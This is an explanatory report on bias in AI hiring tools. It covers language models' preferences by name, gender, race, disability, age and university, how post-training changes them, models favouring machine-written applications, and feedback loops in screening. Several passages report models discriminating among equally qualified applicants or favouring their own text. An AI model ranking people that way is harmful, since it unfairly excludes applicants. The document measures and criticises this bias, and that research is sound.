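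The most direct evidence on the mechanism comes from scientific peer review rather than hiring. In *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini acted as a journal's editor and then as its reviewer. It evaluated ten recent papers many times, with the author's name and university assigned at random. In every field, it gave the same papers lower quality scores when the author was listed at Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus, than at Harvard or Stanford. The effects on recommendations to reject were smaller, and most were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

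Howell and colleagues then had an OpenAI model write CVs for the same fictitious authors. The careers it invented varied greatly with the prestige of the university. Some of the differences exaggerated real ones, and the relation between prestige and tenure was the reverse of that in national data. The model had evidently picked up partly wrong assumptions about what people at each university have achieved. These assumptions are a plausible but unproven cause of the lower scores. They may matter even more in hiring, because a résumé gives a model less to judge than a full paper does and leaves more for it to infer from the name of a university.

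### Names: the direction is not fixed

In 2024, the best-known result was that language models favoured White applicants. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models by putting names associated with Black and White men and women on more than 550 real résumés. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and female-associated names in 11%, according to the University of Washington (2024). They never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These figures measure how often the models preferred a group, not how strongly. Rozado notes in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) that how common a name was in text also affected the rankings. A model could therefore disadvantage some groups partly because their names are rare.

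Prompted chatbot models now mostly show a different pattern. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, with four pairs of fictitious applicants per posting. The two applicants in a pair differed only in whether their names were distinctively Black or White. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview.

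GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted résumés with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. This is larger than the 1.6-point gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found within employers when they sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Of the 13 later models, four showed no significant racial gap, including GPT-5.4-mini, one of the newest. The other nine favoured Black names, by as much as 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and the other two showed no gap.

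GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the race pairs, so most decisions did not depend on the name. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, it chose the applicant with the White name 953 times and the applicant with the Black name 443 times, which produces the 2.12-point gap.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal across model generations. The later results are consistent enough to take seriously, but the earlier half of the trend depends on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model in the study from before 2024. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes another experiment, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo rated about 361,000 résumés and scored women higher than otherwise identical men, with Black women highest and Black men lowest. The model put Black men at a disadvantage in both studies, but the findings for women conflict. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no instead of a score, and the two studies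 used different résumés, so either difference might explain the conflict.

Some studies find no clear effect of names. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache found no significant difference between an English, a Latino and an Arabic name, although they used just one name for each. Rao and colleagues changed the names on 50 transcripts of job interviews with Indian students to suggest a different gender, region or caste, but GPT-4o's scores did not change reliably. However, Gaebler and colleagues found that models rated women and people of colour above White men, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models*.

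These results make it risky to assume that a current language model discriminates in the same direction as past recruiters. Assuming that all current models favour women or Black applicants is equally risky, because some show no gap and the gaps vary with the task.

### What post-training changes

Changes in post-training could explain the reversal after GPT-3.5 Turbo, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but the finished models they compared also differ in size and pre-training text. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would be a better test because everything else would stay the same.

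Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, did this for ten models, as part of a study of 29 models and 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They generated candidate profiles from labour-market data and stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status outright, so the models didn't have to infer race or gender from a name. Overall, the post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. The advantage for women was about as large as the effect of an additional year of education.

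In the ten matched pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the disadvantage for disabled candidates by 152%. These numbers sound enormous because the effects started out small. They imply roughly the following differences in selection rates:

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 3% higher | 13% higher |
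| Black compared with White candidates | 2% higher | 10% higher |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 3% lower | 8% lower |

Before post-training, the models barely responded to anything about the candidates, including their qualifications. A model that chooses almost at random can't discriminate much, but it is also useless for hiring. Post-training multiplied the weights on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5, the effects of gender and race by about five, and the effect of disability by about 2.5. Relative to qualifications, gender and race therefore became somewhat more important and disability became less important. "Amplification" accurately describes the change in selection rates, but much of it reflects a general increase in how strongly the models respond to a profile.

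That general increase can't explain why disability fares worse than gender or race. Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully public data. In its safety post-training data, 4.6% of examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider among examples that advocate equal standing, with 34% fewer for disability than for gender and 40% fewer than for race. This shortage could plausibly explain the larger penalty for disability, but the evidence is a correlation across three groups in one model's data. A proper test would require adding examples about disability, retraining the model and measuring the penalty again.

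Wang and colleagues also compare the models with human employers in earlier experiments, who gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer. The models' 6% disability penalty is much smaller, but the comparison is rough because the human experiments took place in real labour markets, while the models read artificial profiles that stated each candidate's group.

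Post-training can also create a preference against older applicants. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten models from different providers before and after post-training, using graduation dates to indicate age. The post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, with declines in eight of the ten models. In the Olmo models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, the bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. The same step produced the largest improvement in choosing applicants by their skills and experience, so a developer couldn't simply leave it out.

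Howell and colleagues suggest that post-training has not targeted institutional status in the way it has targeted race and gender. This would explain why name effects have shrunk or reversed while a preference for MIT or Harvard remains. None of these studies tested the explanation by comparing university preferences before and after post-training.

### Prompts and output formats

The same model can favour women on one question and men on another. Rozado gave 22 models pairs of CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced the labels between the sexes, the gap disappeared, so the names must have caused it.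 But when the models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, the difference between men's and women's ratings was negligible.

A direct comparison can turn a tiny preference into a large gap. Suppose a model gives one candidate a small bonus $b$ because of an irrelevant feature. Suppose also that the difference between the two candidates' scores on everything else follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model then picks the candidate with the bonus with probability

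$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the bonus is 0.1 points and candidates usually differ by about a point ($\sigma=1$), the model picks the favoured one 54% of the time. If the candidates are nearly identical and $\sigma$ is only 0.1, it picks the favoured one 84% of the time. Experiments that compare near-identical résumés are very good at detecting a preference for this reason, but their percentages can greatly overstate how often it would decide between real applicants, who differ in many other ways.

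The order of the candidates matters too. Most of the models Rozado tested tended to choose whichever CV came first, and Puutio and Lin found the same with ChatGPT. Researchers can cancel this out by showing the model each pair in both orders. An employer who pastes in applications alphabetically and asks for the best one would unintentionally give an advantage to candidates whose surnames come early in the alphabet.

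The gender gap can change direction depending on what the model is asked to produce. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with identical work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated each applicant's salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the men's versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

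GPT-4o-mini chose women more often in Rozado's study, but in the study by Keita and colleagues, it estimated men's salaries $899 higher on average when acting as a recruiter. This may be because a salary estimate is partly a prediction of actual pay, which is lower for women, while a choice between candidates is closer to the kind of judgement that post-training tries to make fair. The descriptive words also account for a large part of the salary gap. When both versions used the same words, the man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

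The role in the prompt made the gap larger for some models and smaller for others, so an employer can't rely on a particular wording to remove it. According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer.

### Preference for machine-written text

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their applications, and the employer's model may favour text that resembles its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* tests this with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before such models were common. The researchers removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had several models write a replacement from the rest. Each model then compared its own summary of each person with the human-written one and chose the stronger.

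The study reports a self-preference of between 67% and 82% for the major models. This is easy to misread as the share of comparisons in which a model chose its own text. It is in fact the difference between two selection rates. If the model picks its own summary with probability $p$, it picks the human one with probability $1-p$, and the self-preference is

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

A self-preference of 82% means that the model chose its own text 91% of the time, and a self-preference of 67% means that it did so about 84% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written summaries. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

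The preference may arise simply because the models write better summaries. The researchers controlled for length, tone, vocabulary and similar features, and most of the preference remained. They also asked people to judge the summaries, but only three people judged each combination of sources, with 30 pairs each. So few judgements make it hard to rule out a difference in quality.

A more serious problem with the term "self-preference" is that a model might favor machine-written text in general. Comparisons between models suggest that this explains much of the effect. DeepSeek-V3 had a self-preference of 69% against LLaMA 3.3-70B but only 28% against GPT-4o, and neither GPT-4o nor LLaMA consistently preferred its own text to another model's. Applicants who write without AI may therefore be at a disadvantage with most of these evaluators, while those who use a different AI tool from the employer's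 may lose little. Telling the evaluator to ignore who wrote the text, or taking a vote that included smaller models, reduced the preference for machine over human writing by 17% to 63%.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with newer models and more realistic applications. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash gained the most, averaging 0.45 points above an evaluator's usual score, and those by Llama-3.1-8B lost the most, averaging 0.53 points below. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. Self-preference was modest in this setting, at 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.19 for GPT-5-mini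 and practically zero for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Pagan and colleagues tested whether this could change who gets an interview. They divided the candidates for each job into a stronger and a weaker half by their CVs and gave each half letters from a different model. In the worst combination, the stronger half used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker half used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the difference in letters. About two more would have lost theirs even if everyone had used the same model, because adding any letter changes some scores.

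The large effects in the earlier study are compatible with the small ones that Pagan and colleagues found. The earlier study had each model choose between two summaries of the same person, which differed in little except style, while Pagan and colleagues let the evaluators see real differences between candidates. Their experiment had no human-written letters, however, so it doesn't show that the disadvantage for people who write their own applications has gone away.

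The preferences seem to come from ordinary features of the writing rather than from a hidden signature. The evaluators gave higher scores to letters that closely matched the meaning of the job advertisement and, to a lesser extent, letters that were easier to read. Once Pagan and colleagues accounted for about twenty such features, knowing which model wrote a letter did almost nothing more to explain its score. A closer match to the advertisement might be a sign of effort when a person writes the letter, but it can't be in this experiment, because the models that wrote each candidate's letters had the same information.

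The way people speak may also affect their scores. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate interview transcripts from job seekers in the UK and India, with names and places removed. The models gave the Indian transcripts lower hiring scores. The gap was still more than 0.4 points on a five-point scale after the researchers controlled for sentence length, vocabulary and readability. But the Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older, and no human recruiters rated the answers. Some of the gap could reflect the UK group's greater experience or better answers.

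### Preferences that different models share

A candidate who faces biased recruiters at one employer can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if other employers use models with the same bias. The studies of names and gender found similar results across many providers. All 22 models that Rozado tested favoured women. So did every post-trained model that Wang and colleagues tested, and all but two of those also favoured Black candidates. The evaluators in Pagan and colleagues' experiment also tended to agree about which model had written the best letter for a candidate, although much less so when they could see the CV. Similar training text and post-training methods could cause such agreement without any contact between the companies.

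Bone and colleagues had their ten models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, then calculated how often all ten would reject the same person. This would happen to about 0.1% of candidates if each model chose independently at random, and to half of them if the models always agreed. The rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it.

Most of the increase probably has nothing to do with bias. Post-training made the models better at recognising relevant skills and experience, so they agreed more about who was the weaker candidate. A candidate rejected by every model has therefore not necessarily been discriminated against. However, the rate of rejection by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, even though the candidates' qualifications were the same in each group. Age was the main reason for the difference.

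All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the exact rates may not hold for the larger models that employers can rent. In practice, many employers may use the same model, which would make their rejections more alike than those of the ten models, while different prompts and human decisions would make them less alike. Not all models share these preferences, since GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender in Gao and colleagues' test.

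## Preferences that form while a tool is in use

The preferences in the last two sections come from past recruiters or from a language model's training, so they exist before a tool assesses its first applicant. A tool can also start with no preference and acquire one from the results of its own choices, because it learns only about the people it selects. This can happen even if all groups of applicants are equally good and the employer records every result correctly.

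### Exploring and exploiting

Suppose a company hires one graduate at a time from University A or University B. In fact, 80% of the graduates of each do well, but the company doesn't know this. It starts with an estimate of 50% for both. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures from a university, its estimate becomes $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. It always hires from the university with the higher estimate and tosses a coin if they are equal. The coin picks B, and the first hire turns out badly:

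| Hire | University | Result | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | B | Failure | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | A | Success | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | A | Success | 75% | 33% |
| 4 | A | Failure | 60% | 33% |
| 5 | A | Success | 67% | 33% |

The company now has no reason to hire from B again. After the second hire, the chance that A's estimate ever falls as low as 33% is less than 1%. The estimate for B is far too low, but only another hire from B could correct it. If the company had been too optimistic about A, it would have found out, because it keeps hiring from A.

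A preference can form without the bad luck. If the first hire from B had done well, B's estimate would have risen to 67% while A's stayed at 50%. In three out of four such cases, B's estimate never falls back to 50%, so the company never hires anyone from A.

Choosing whoever looks best on current evidence is called exploitation. Choosing someone to learn more about a less familiar option is called exploration, and it can lead to worse hires. If only half of B's graduates did well, ten trial hires from B would produce about three fewer good employees than ten hires from A. The company has to decide whether to take this risk before it knows how good B's graduates are. Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts.

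### False impressions of equal groups

A more sophisticated strategy than the company's can produce the same result. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, simulated an agent that repeatedly chose a partner from one of four groups. The agent used Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each group with a probability equal to the chance, given the results so far, that it is the best. The agent therefore kept trying uncertain groups, but less often as one group built up a good record.

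In 50 simulations of 40 rounds each, every group had a 90% success rate, but the agent still chose one group much more often than the others and ended up with a higher estimate of that group's success rate. When the success rates differed (10%, 30%, 50% and 90%), the same method favoured the best group and estimated most of the rates accurately. With four equally good groups, the agent formed inaccurate estimates of the groups it chose less often because accurate ones would not have increased its reward.

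Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in two online experiments with 2,404 people. Participants visited the fictional Toma City and chose business partners from four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, earning a cent for each success. The groups were invented, so participants had no earlier stereotypes about them and didn't belong to any of them.

This game had only one kind of choice, so it tested whether people came to favour one group overall. In 2025, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske published a hiring version with many different jobs, which could also test whether people sorted the groups into different kinds of work.

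### Language models as hiring managers

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play the hiring game. Each model was given the role of consultant to the mayor of Toma City. The goal was to make as many good hires as possible. In each of 40 rounds, the model was given a job opening and four applicants, one from each group, identified only by group name. It chose one and was immediately told whether that person was a good fit. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model was not told this.

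The 20 jobs fell into four types, based on how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers high on competence only, childcare aides high on warmth only, and janitors low on both. Wu and colleagues ran the game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt.

They measured the sorting with a stratification index. Let $p_{g,j}$ be the share of group $g$'s hires that were in job type $j$. The entropy of the group's jobs measures how evenly they are spread:

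$$H_g=-\sum_{j=1}^{4}p_{g,j}\log_2 p_{g,j}$$

The entropy of a group's hires is 2 bits if they are spread evenly over the four job types and 0 if they are all in one. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, averaged over all runs, so it ranges from 0, when there is no sorting, to 2, when every group works in only one type of job.

| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
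| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, and ten random draws rarely split evenly. The figure for people comes from 200 participants in the 2025 experiment. If every group had 90% of its hires in one job type and the rest spread evenly over the other three, the index would be 1.37, close to the models' average. By the same calculation, the score for people corresponds to about three-quarters of each group's hires being in one job type, and the score for o3 corresponds to 98%.

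Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more than their predecessors did. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test of whether a model relies on social stereotypes when answering questions, tended to do worse in this game. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results, even though the results in this case were just noise.

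I am wary of concluding from this that older models were fairer. The index measures sorting between types of job, not overall favouritism. A manager who hired only Tufas for every job would score zero because the Tufas' jobs would be evenly spread. A low score can therefore mean that a model treated the groups alike or that it hired one group for almost everything.

All the models in the table are now out of date. Wu and colleagues presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2026, and the abstract in *Oral 3C LLM Social Impact & Interpretability* has the same conclusions as before. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the newest models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It also reports that language models scored 65% higher than people, but this is exactly the gap between 1.39 and 0.84, the figures for the 2025 models,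 so we can infer little from it about how the newer models scored.

### Evidence that the models learned the pattern during the game

The models might have sorted the groups because of something in their training; "Tufa", for example, might resemble words that appear near "doctor". If so, each group should get the same jobs in every run. To test this, Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's mix of jobs changed between runs, on a scale where zero means no change. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. The Tufas might become doctors in one run and janitors in the next, depending on who succeeded early on.

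Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered directly, the variation between its runs was only 0.30, so some of its very strong sorting may have come from associations it already had. In another experiment that supports this possibility, Wu and colleagues asked each model to fill single vacancies, with no earlier results to learn from, and combined 400 of these choices into one index. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, at 0.234, while 400 random choices would average only about 0.02. Wu and colleagues consider all the scores low because they are below 0.25, but that is the random level for games of 40 hires.

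The models' training mattered much more when the groups were real. Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs stereotypically associated with each. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted them about as strongly as before, with scores between 1.21 and 1.52, but the variation between runs fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. The models were mostly reproducing familiar stereotypes. Preferences learned from a few early results may therefore matter most for features that a model doesn't already have strong associations with, such as an obscure college or an unusual previous employer.

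### What reduced the sorting

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the index for most of them, but often not by a statistically significant amount. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, had no significant effect on three of the four models tested. The index for the fourth, Qwen 2.5-72B, fell to 0.91, still above the human score. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 1.11 and 1.42 when they used a standard framework for AI agents and made each hire by calling a tool.

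Making success rarer worked better. When only 10% of hires succeeded, early choices usually failed and most models tried more groups. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 with step-by-step reasoning, but still 1.23 without it. GPT-4o was the fairest model at the 10% success rate, but its score rose back to 0.60 with reasoning and 0.82 without when success rates varied realistically between jobs. Employers can't choose how difficult their jobs are, so this result is more useful for explaining the sorting than for preventing it.

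More information about the applicants also reduced sorting. In a version of the game about settling refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. A résumé contains far more than the name of a group, but in the original game only that name distinguished the applicants. The prompt also mentioned that jobs may require different kinds of skills. Both features of the game push a model towards matching groups to jobs, so real screening should produce an index below 1.39, although Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7 in the refugee game with the additional information.

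The most effective change was to pay for variety. Wu and colleagues added a bonus of

$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

to each hire, where $n$ is the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. Almost all the models then scored below both random assignment and people who were offered the same bonus. Gemini remained biased. Telling a model to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, helped much less.

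The bonus works partly because it changes which strategy is best. In the original game, every strategy earns 36 points on average, so a model loses nothing by sorting the groups. With the bonus, spreading ten hires over the four groups earns about 6.7 extra points, while hiring from only one group earns 2.9. The models' response shows that they can follow a new incentive, but they may still be drawing conclusions from too little evidence. The bonus also lowered the success rate when Wu and colleagues made each group truly better at one type of job.

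Another test measured whether the models could find such differences. Each of four groups had a 90% success rate in its best type of job and 75% in its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, and doubling the number of rounds didn't help. Wu and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration. But even a manager who tried all four groups equally often and compared their results in that type of job would be right only about a third of the time after 40 rounds, and 39% of the time after 80.

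### From the game to a screening tool

A real employer may wait months to learn whether someone is good at the job, and even then the evidence is often unclear. A prompted model that reads each résumé in a new conversation has no information about how earlier hires turned out, so it can't develop a preference in this way. The risk arises when a model has a memory of its past recommendations and their results, or when an employer pastes in notes on how recent hires are doing. Slow feedback might make the problem less frequent, but it would also leave a model with only a few results to generalise from.

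### Retraining on a tool's own selections

Unlike an agent, a classifier doesn't remember individual cases, but its developer may retrain it on newer data. If the tool influenced who was hired, the new data partly reflect its earlier recommendations.

In the earlier example, a software company's recruiters hired 35% of applicants from University A and 17.5% of the others, although half of each group was qualified. Suppose a model trained on those decisions screens 1,000 new applicants, again with 200 from University A. It recommends its top 200, all of them from A. This time the interviewers are fair and hire the 100 who are qualified. The company adds the year's results to its data, marks everyone else "not hired" and retrains the model. It repeats the process the next year.

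| Training data | Hired from A | Hired from elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' decisions | 70 of 200 (35%) | 140 of 800 (17.5%) | 2.0 |
| Plus one year with the tool | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 140 of 1,600 (8.8%) | 4.9 |
| Plus two years with the tool | 270 of 600 (45%) | 140 of 2,400 (5.8%) | 7.7 |

The preference for A has almost quadrupled, even though no interviewer made a biased decision after the tool came into use. The model's predictions would also look increasingly accurate, because applicants from other universities are almost never hired.

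The company could instead leave out everyone it didn't interview. The estimate for other universities would then stop falling, but it would stay at 17.5% indefinitely because the company would get no new evidence. It would do better to reserve 20 of the 200 interviews for randomly chosen applicants from other universities. About ten of them would be hired, the same rate as for A. The estimate's margin of error would be about 22 percentage points after one year and about 10 after five.

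There is little evidence about how often such loops occur in deployed hiring tools. Finding one would require successive versions of a vendor's training data and a record of which hires the tool had recommended. But the conditions for a loop are easy to meet. If a pymetrics client had its model rebuilt after a few years, some of the employees used as examples would probably be people the earlier version had recommended.

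### A screening algorithm that explores

Random interviews spend as much effort on applicants the company understands well as on those it doesn't. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé-screening algorithm that aims its exploration at the second kind. It adds what MIT Sloan calls an "exploration bonus" for candidates whose quality the firm knows least about. In simplified form, the score for applicant $i$ is

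$$\text{score}_i=\hat p_i+c\,\hat\sigma_i$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the estimated chance of success, $\hat\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $c$ determines how much the firm values learning. Suppose a typical graduate of University A has an estimated chance of 30%, with an uncertainty of 2 points. An applicant with an unusual background has an estimated chance of 25%, with an uncertainty of 8 points. With $c=1$, the scores are 32 and 33, so the unusual applicant gets the interview. As similar people are interviewed, the uncertainty shrinks and the bonus disappears. The firm then prefers these applicants only if they have turned out to be good.

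Li and colleagues tested the method on applications for professional services jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared it with two conventional models, one trained once and the other updated as new results came in, according to *In AI-Powered Recruiting, Algorithm Design Matters — a Lot*. The algorithm with the bonus chose a more diverse group of applicants than the company's recruiters had, and those applicants were more likely to be hired. The conventional models also raised the hiring rate, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had. Updating a model is therefore not enough to maintain diversity if it still chooses only the applicants with the highest estimates.

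This is good evidence that accuracy and diversity needn't conflict in screening, but the comparison used past applications. The company never interviewed some of the people the new algorithm would have chosen, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how they would have done. The algorithm also gives the bonus to anyone unusual, whether they went to an overlooked college or have an odd career history that has nothing to do with the job. Li and colleagues counted applicants as successful if the company hired them, so their method relies on fair interviews, as Cowgill's did.

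## What a reviewer can and cannot see

Many employers rely on human reviewers to catch unintended preferences, whether these come from past hiring, a language model or the tool's own results. But a preference is a pattern across many applications, and a recruiter normally sees only a shortlist.

Suppose the software company's tool favours University A in the same proportions as its recruiters did. It shortlists 70 of the 200 applicants from A and 140 of the 800 others, and 86% of those shortlisted from each group are qualified. A recruiter who carefully reads every shortlisted file will find that the A graduates are as likely to be qualified as the rest. The evidence of the preference is among the rejected applicants, whom she doesn't see. The tool turned down 40% of the qualified applicants from A and 70% of the qualified applicants from elsewhere.

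### Counting graduates in fifteen files

The recruiter could still count universities. A graduates are 20% of the applicants and 33% of the shortlist, so if she reads 15 shortlisted files, she should expect five from A instead of three. The probability of finding at least $k$ of them is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{15}\binom{15}{i}p^i(1-p)^{15-i}$$

where $p$ is 0.2 if the tool has no preference and 1/3 if it has this one:

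| A graduates among 15 files | Probability without the preference | Probability with the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 16% | 60% |
| 6 or more | 6% | 38% |
| 7 or more | 2% | 20% |

Five or more would occur by chance about one time in six. The usual 5% standard of significance requires at least seven, and if she waited for that many, she would miss the preference four times out of five.

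To have an 80% chance of detecting it at that standard, she would need about 80 shortlisted files:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.2\times0.8}+0.84\sqrt{\tfrac13\times\tfrac23}}{\tfrac13-0.2}\right)^2\approx 78$$

This assumes she knows that 20% of the applicants came from A. If she had to estimate that share from a random sample of rejected applications, she would need about 100 of those and 100 shortlisted ones.

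She would also need to know what to count. If 20 unrelated features each appear in 20% of applications, about three of them will appear five or more times in her 15 files by chance. A recruiter who investigated every such cluster would waste most of her effort.

Few recruiters have time to review résumés in detail. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lerner in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. At that pace, 15 files take less than eight minutes. In a half-day workshop described in *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025), 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers said that hiring decisions usually leave little time for detailed review.

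Very strong preferences are easier to spot. If the tool used only the university and took the top 200 applicants, all 15 files would come from A, and anyone who glanced at the education section would notice. Weak preferences are almost impossible to notice. If a tool advances 53% of one group and 50% of another group of equal size, the first group makes up 51.5% of the shortlist, and a reviewer would need more than 9,000 shortlisted files to detect the imbalance.

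*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found effects of roughly three to five percentage points in language models, using between 766 and 2,500 applications per feature. It needed far fewer than 9,000 because it used correspondence tests, which compare versions of the same application so that most of the other variation cancels out. A recruiter can't make this comparison because they see only one version of each application.

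### Applicants who never reach the reviewer

People are also poor at allowing for the applicants they can't see, even when they have enough information to do so. Hsee and Li (2022) ran ten experiments on this in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*. In one, 448 Americans read about a school principal who hired half of a pool of equally qualified teachers. Women were 20% of the applicants, 20% of those hired and 20% of those rejected, so the principal had treated the sexes alike. Participants tended to think he discriminated against women if they saw the figures for the people hired, and against men if they saw the figures for the people rejected.

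Hsee and Li attribute this to two habits. People judge the group in front of them without working out the other one, and they expect that group to be evenly split, whatever the pool looks like. In a similar experiment, nearly everyone could calculate the missing figures when asked, but those who could still showed the effect. In another experiment, prompting people to calculate those figures before judging eliminated the effect.

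A recruiter with these habits can make errors in both directions. A shortlist with 20% women looks suspicious to her even if only 20% of the applicants were women. One with 40% looks much better, but it would be a bad sign if women made up 60% of the applicants. The prompt that worked in the experiment wouldn't help her unless the employer also told her the makeup of the applicant pool. Participants could work out the missing information from what Hsee and Li had told them, but she can't.

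Some employers let reviewers look beyond the list. At the Danish job site Jobindex, recruiters supplement the tool's recommendations with their own manual searches, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). These searches can find good candidates the tool passed over, but they don't produce a random sample of those candidates. A recruiter who likes University A, for example, may search for its graduates.

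The people a tool rejects are no better able to identify the cause. In interviews for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), job seekers said that software had filtered them out before any human saw them, and that a person might have forgiven a badly formatted résumé. They may be right, but they couldn't compare their applications with the ones that got through.

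Even the files that reach a reviewer may have passed through a model first. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) describes recruiters who use AI to draft the criteria for assessing candidates and to summarise interviews. Some summaries go to the hiring manager with little sign that anyone has checked them. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best project, the manager has no way to notice. However, one recruiter who used AI to create assessment materials said the team didn't use it much to assess applications.

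### Why a university raises less suspicion than a name

Even if the recruiter notices that 5 of her 15 files come from University A, she can easily think of an innocent explanation. The university a candidate attended, unlike their first name, may be evidence of skill.

Research on how people recognise discrimination suggests other reasons why the reviewer might not question a tool's preference for one university. People compare a case with a prototype, a shared idea of what discrimination typically looks like. In-Mind's *Does discrimination fit a prototype?* gives the example of a shop cashier who searches a Black customer he wrongly suspects of theft. A ranking that puts one university's graduates a little higher doesn't look much like this, even if most of those graduates are men.

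Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, studied such judgements in five experiments, mostly about pay rises. Participants learned a rule for who deserved a rise, then looked at many employees' scores, names and portraits and flagged decisions that might be biased. Because the rule settled which decisions were unfair, the researchers could measure how well people distinguish fair decisions from unfair ones separately from how much evidence they want before they suspect discrimination. Most earlier studies had mixed the two together.

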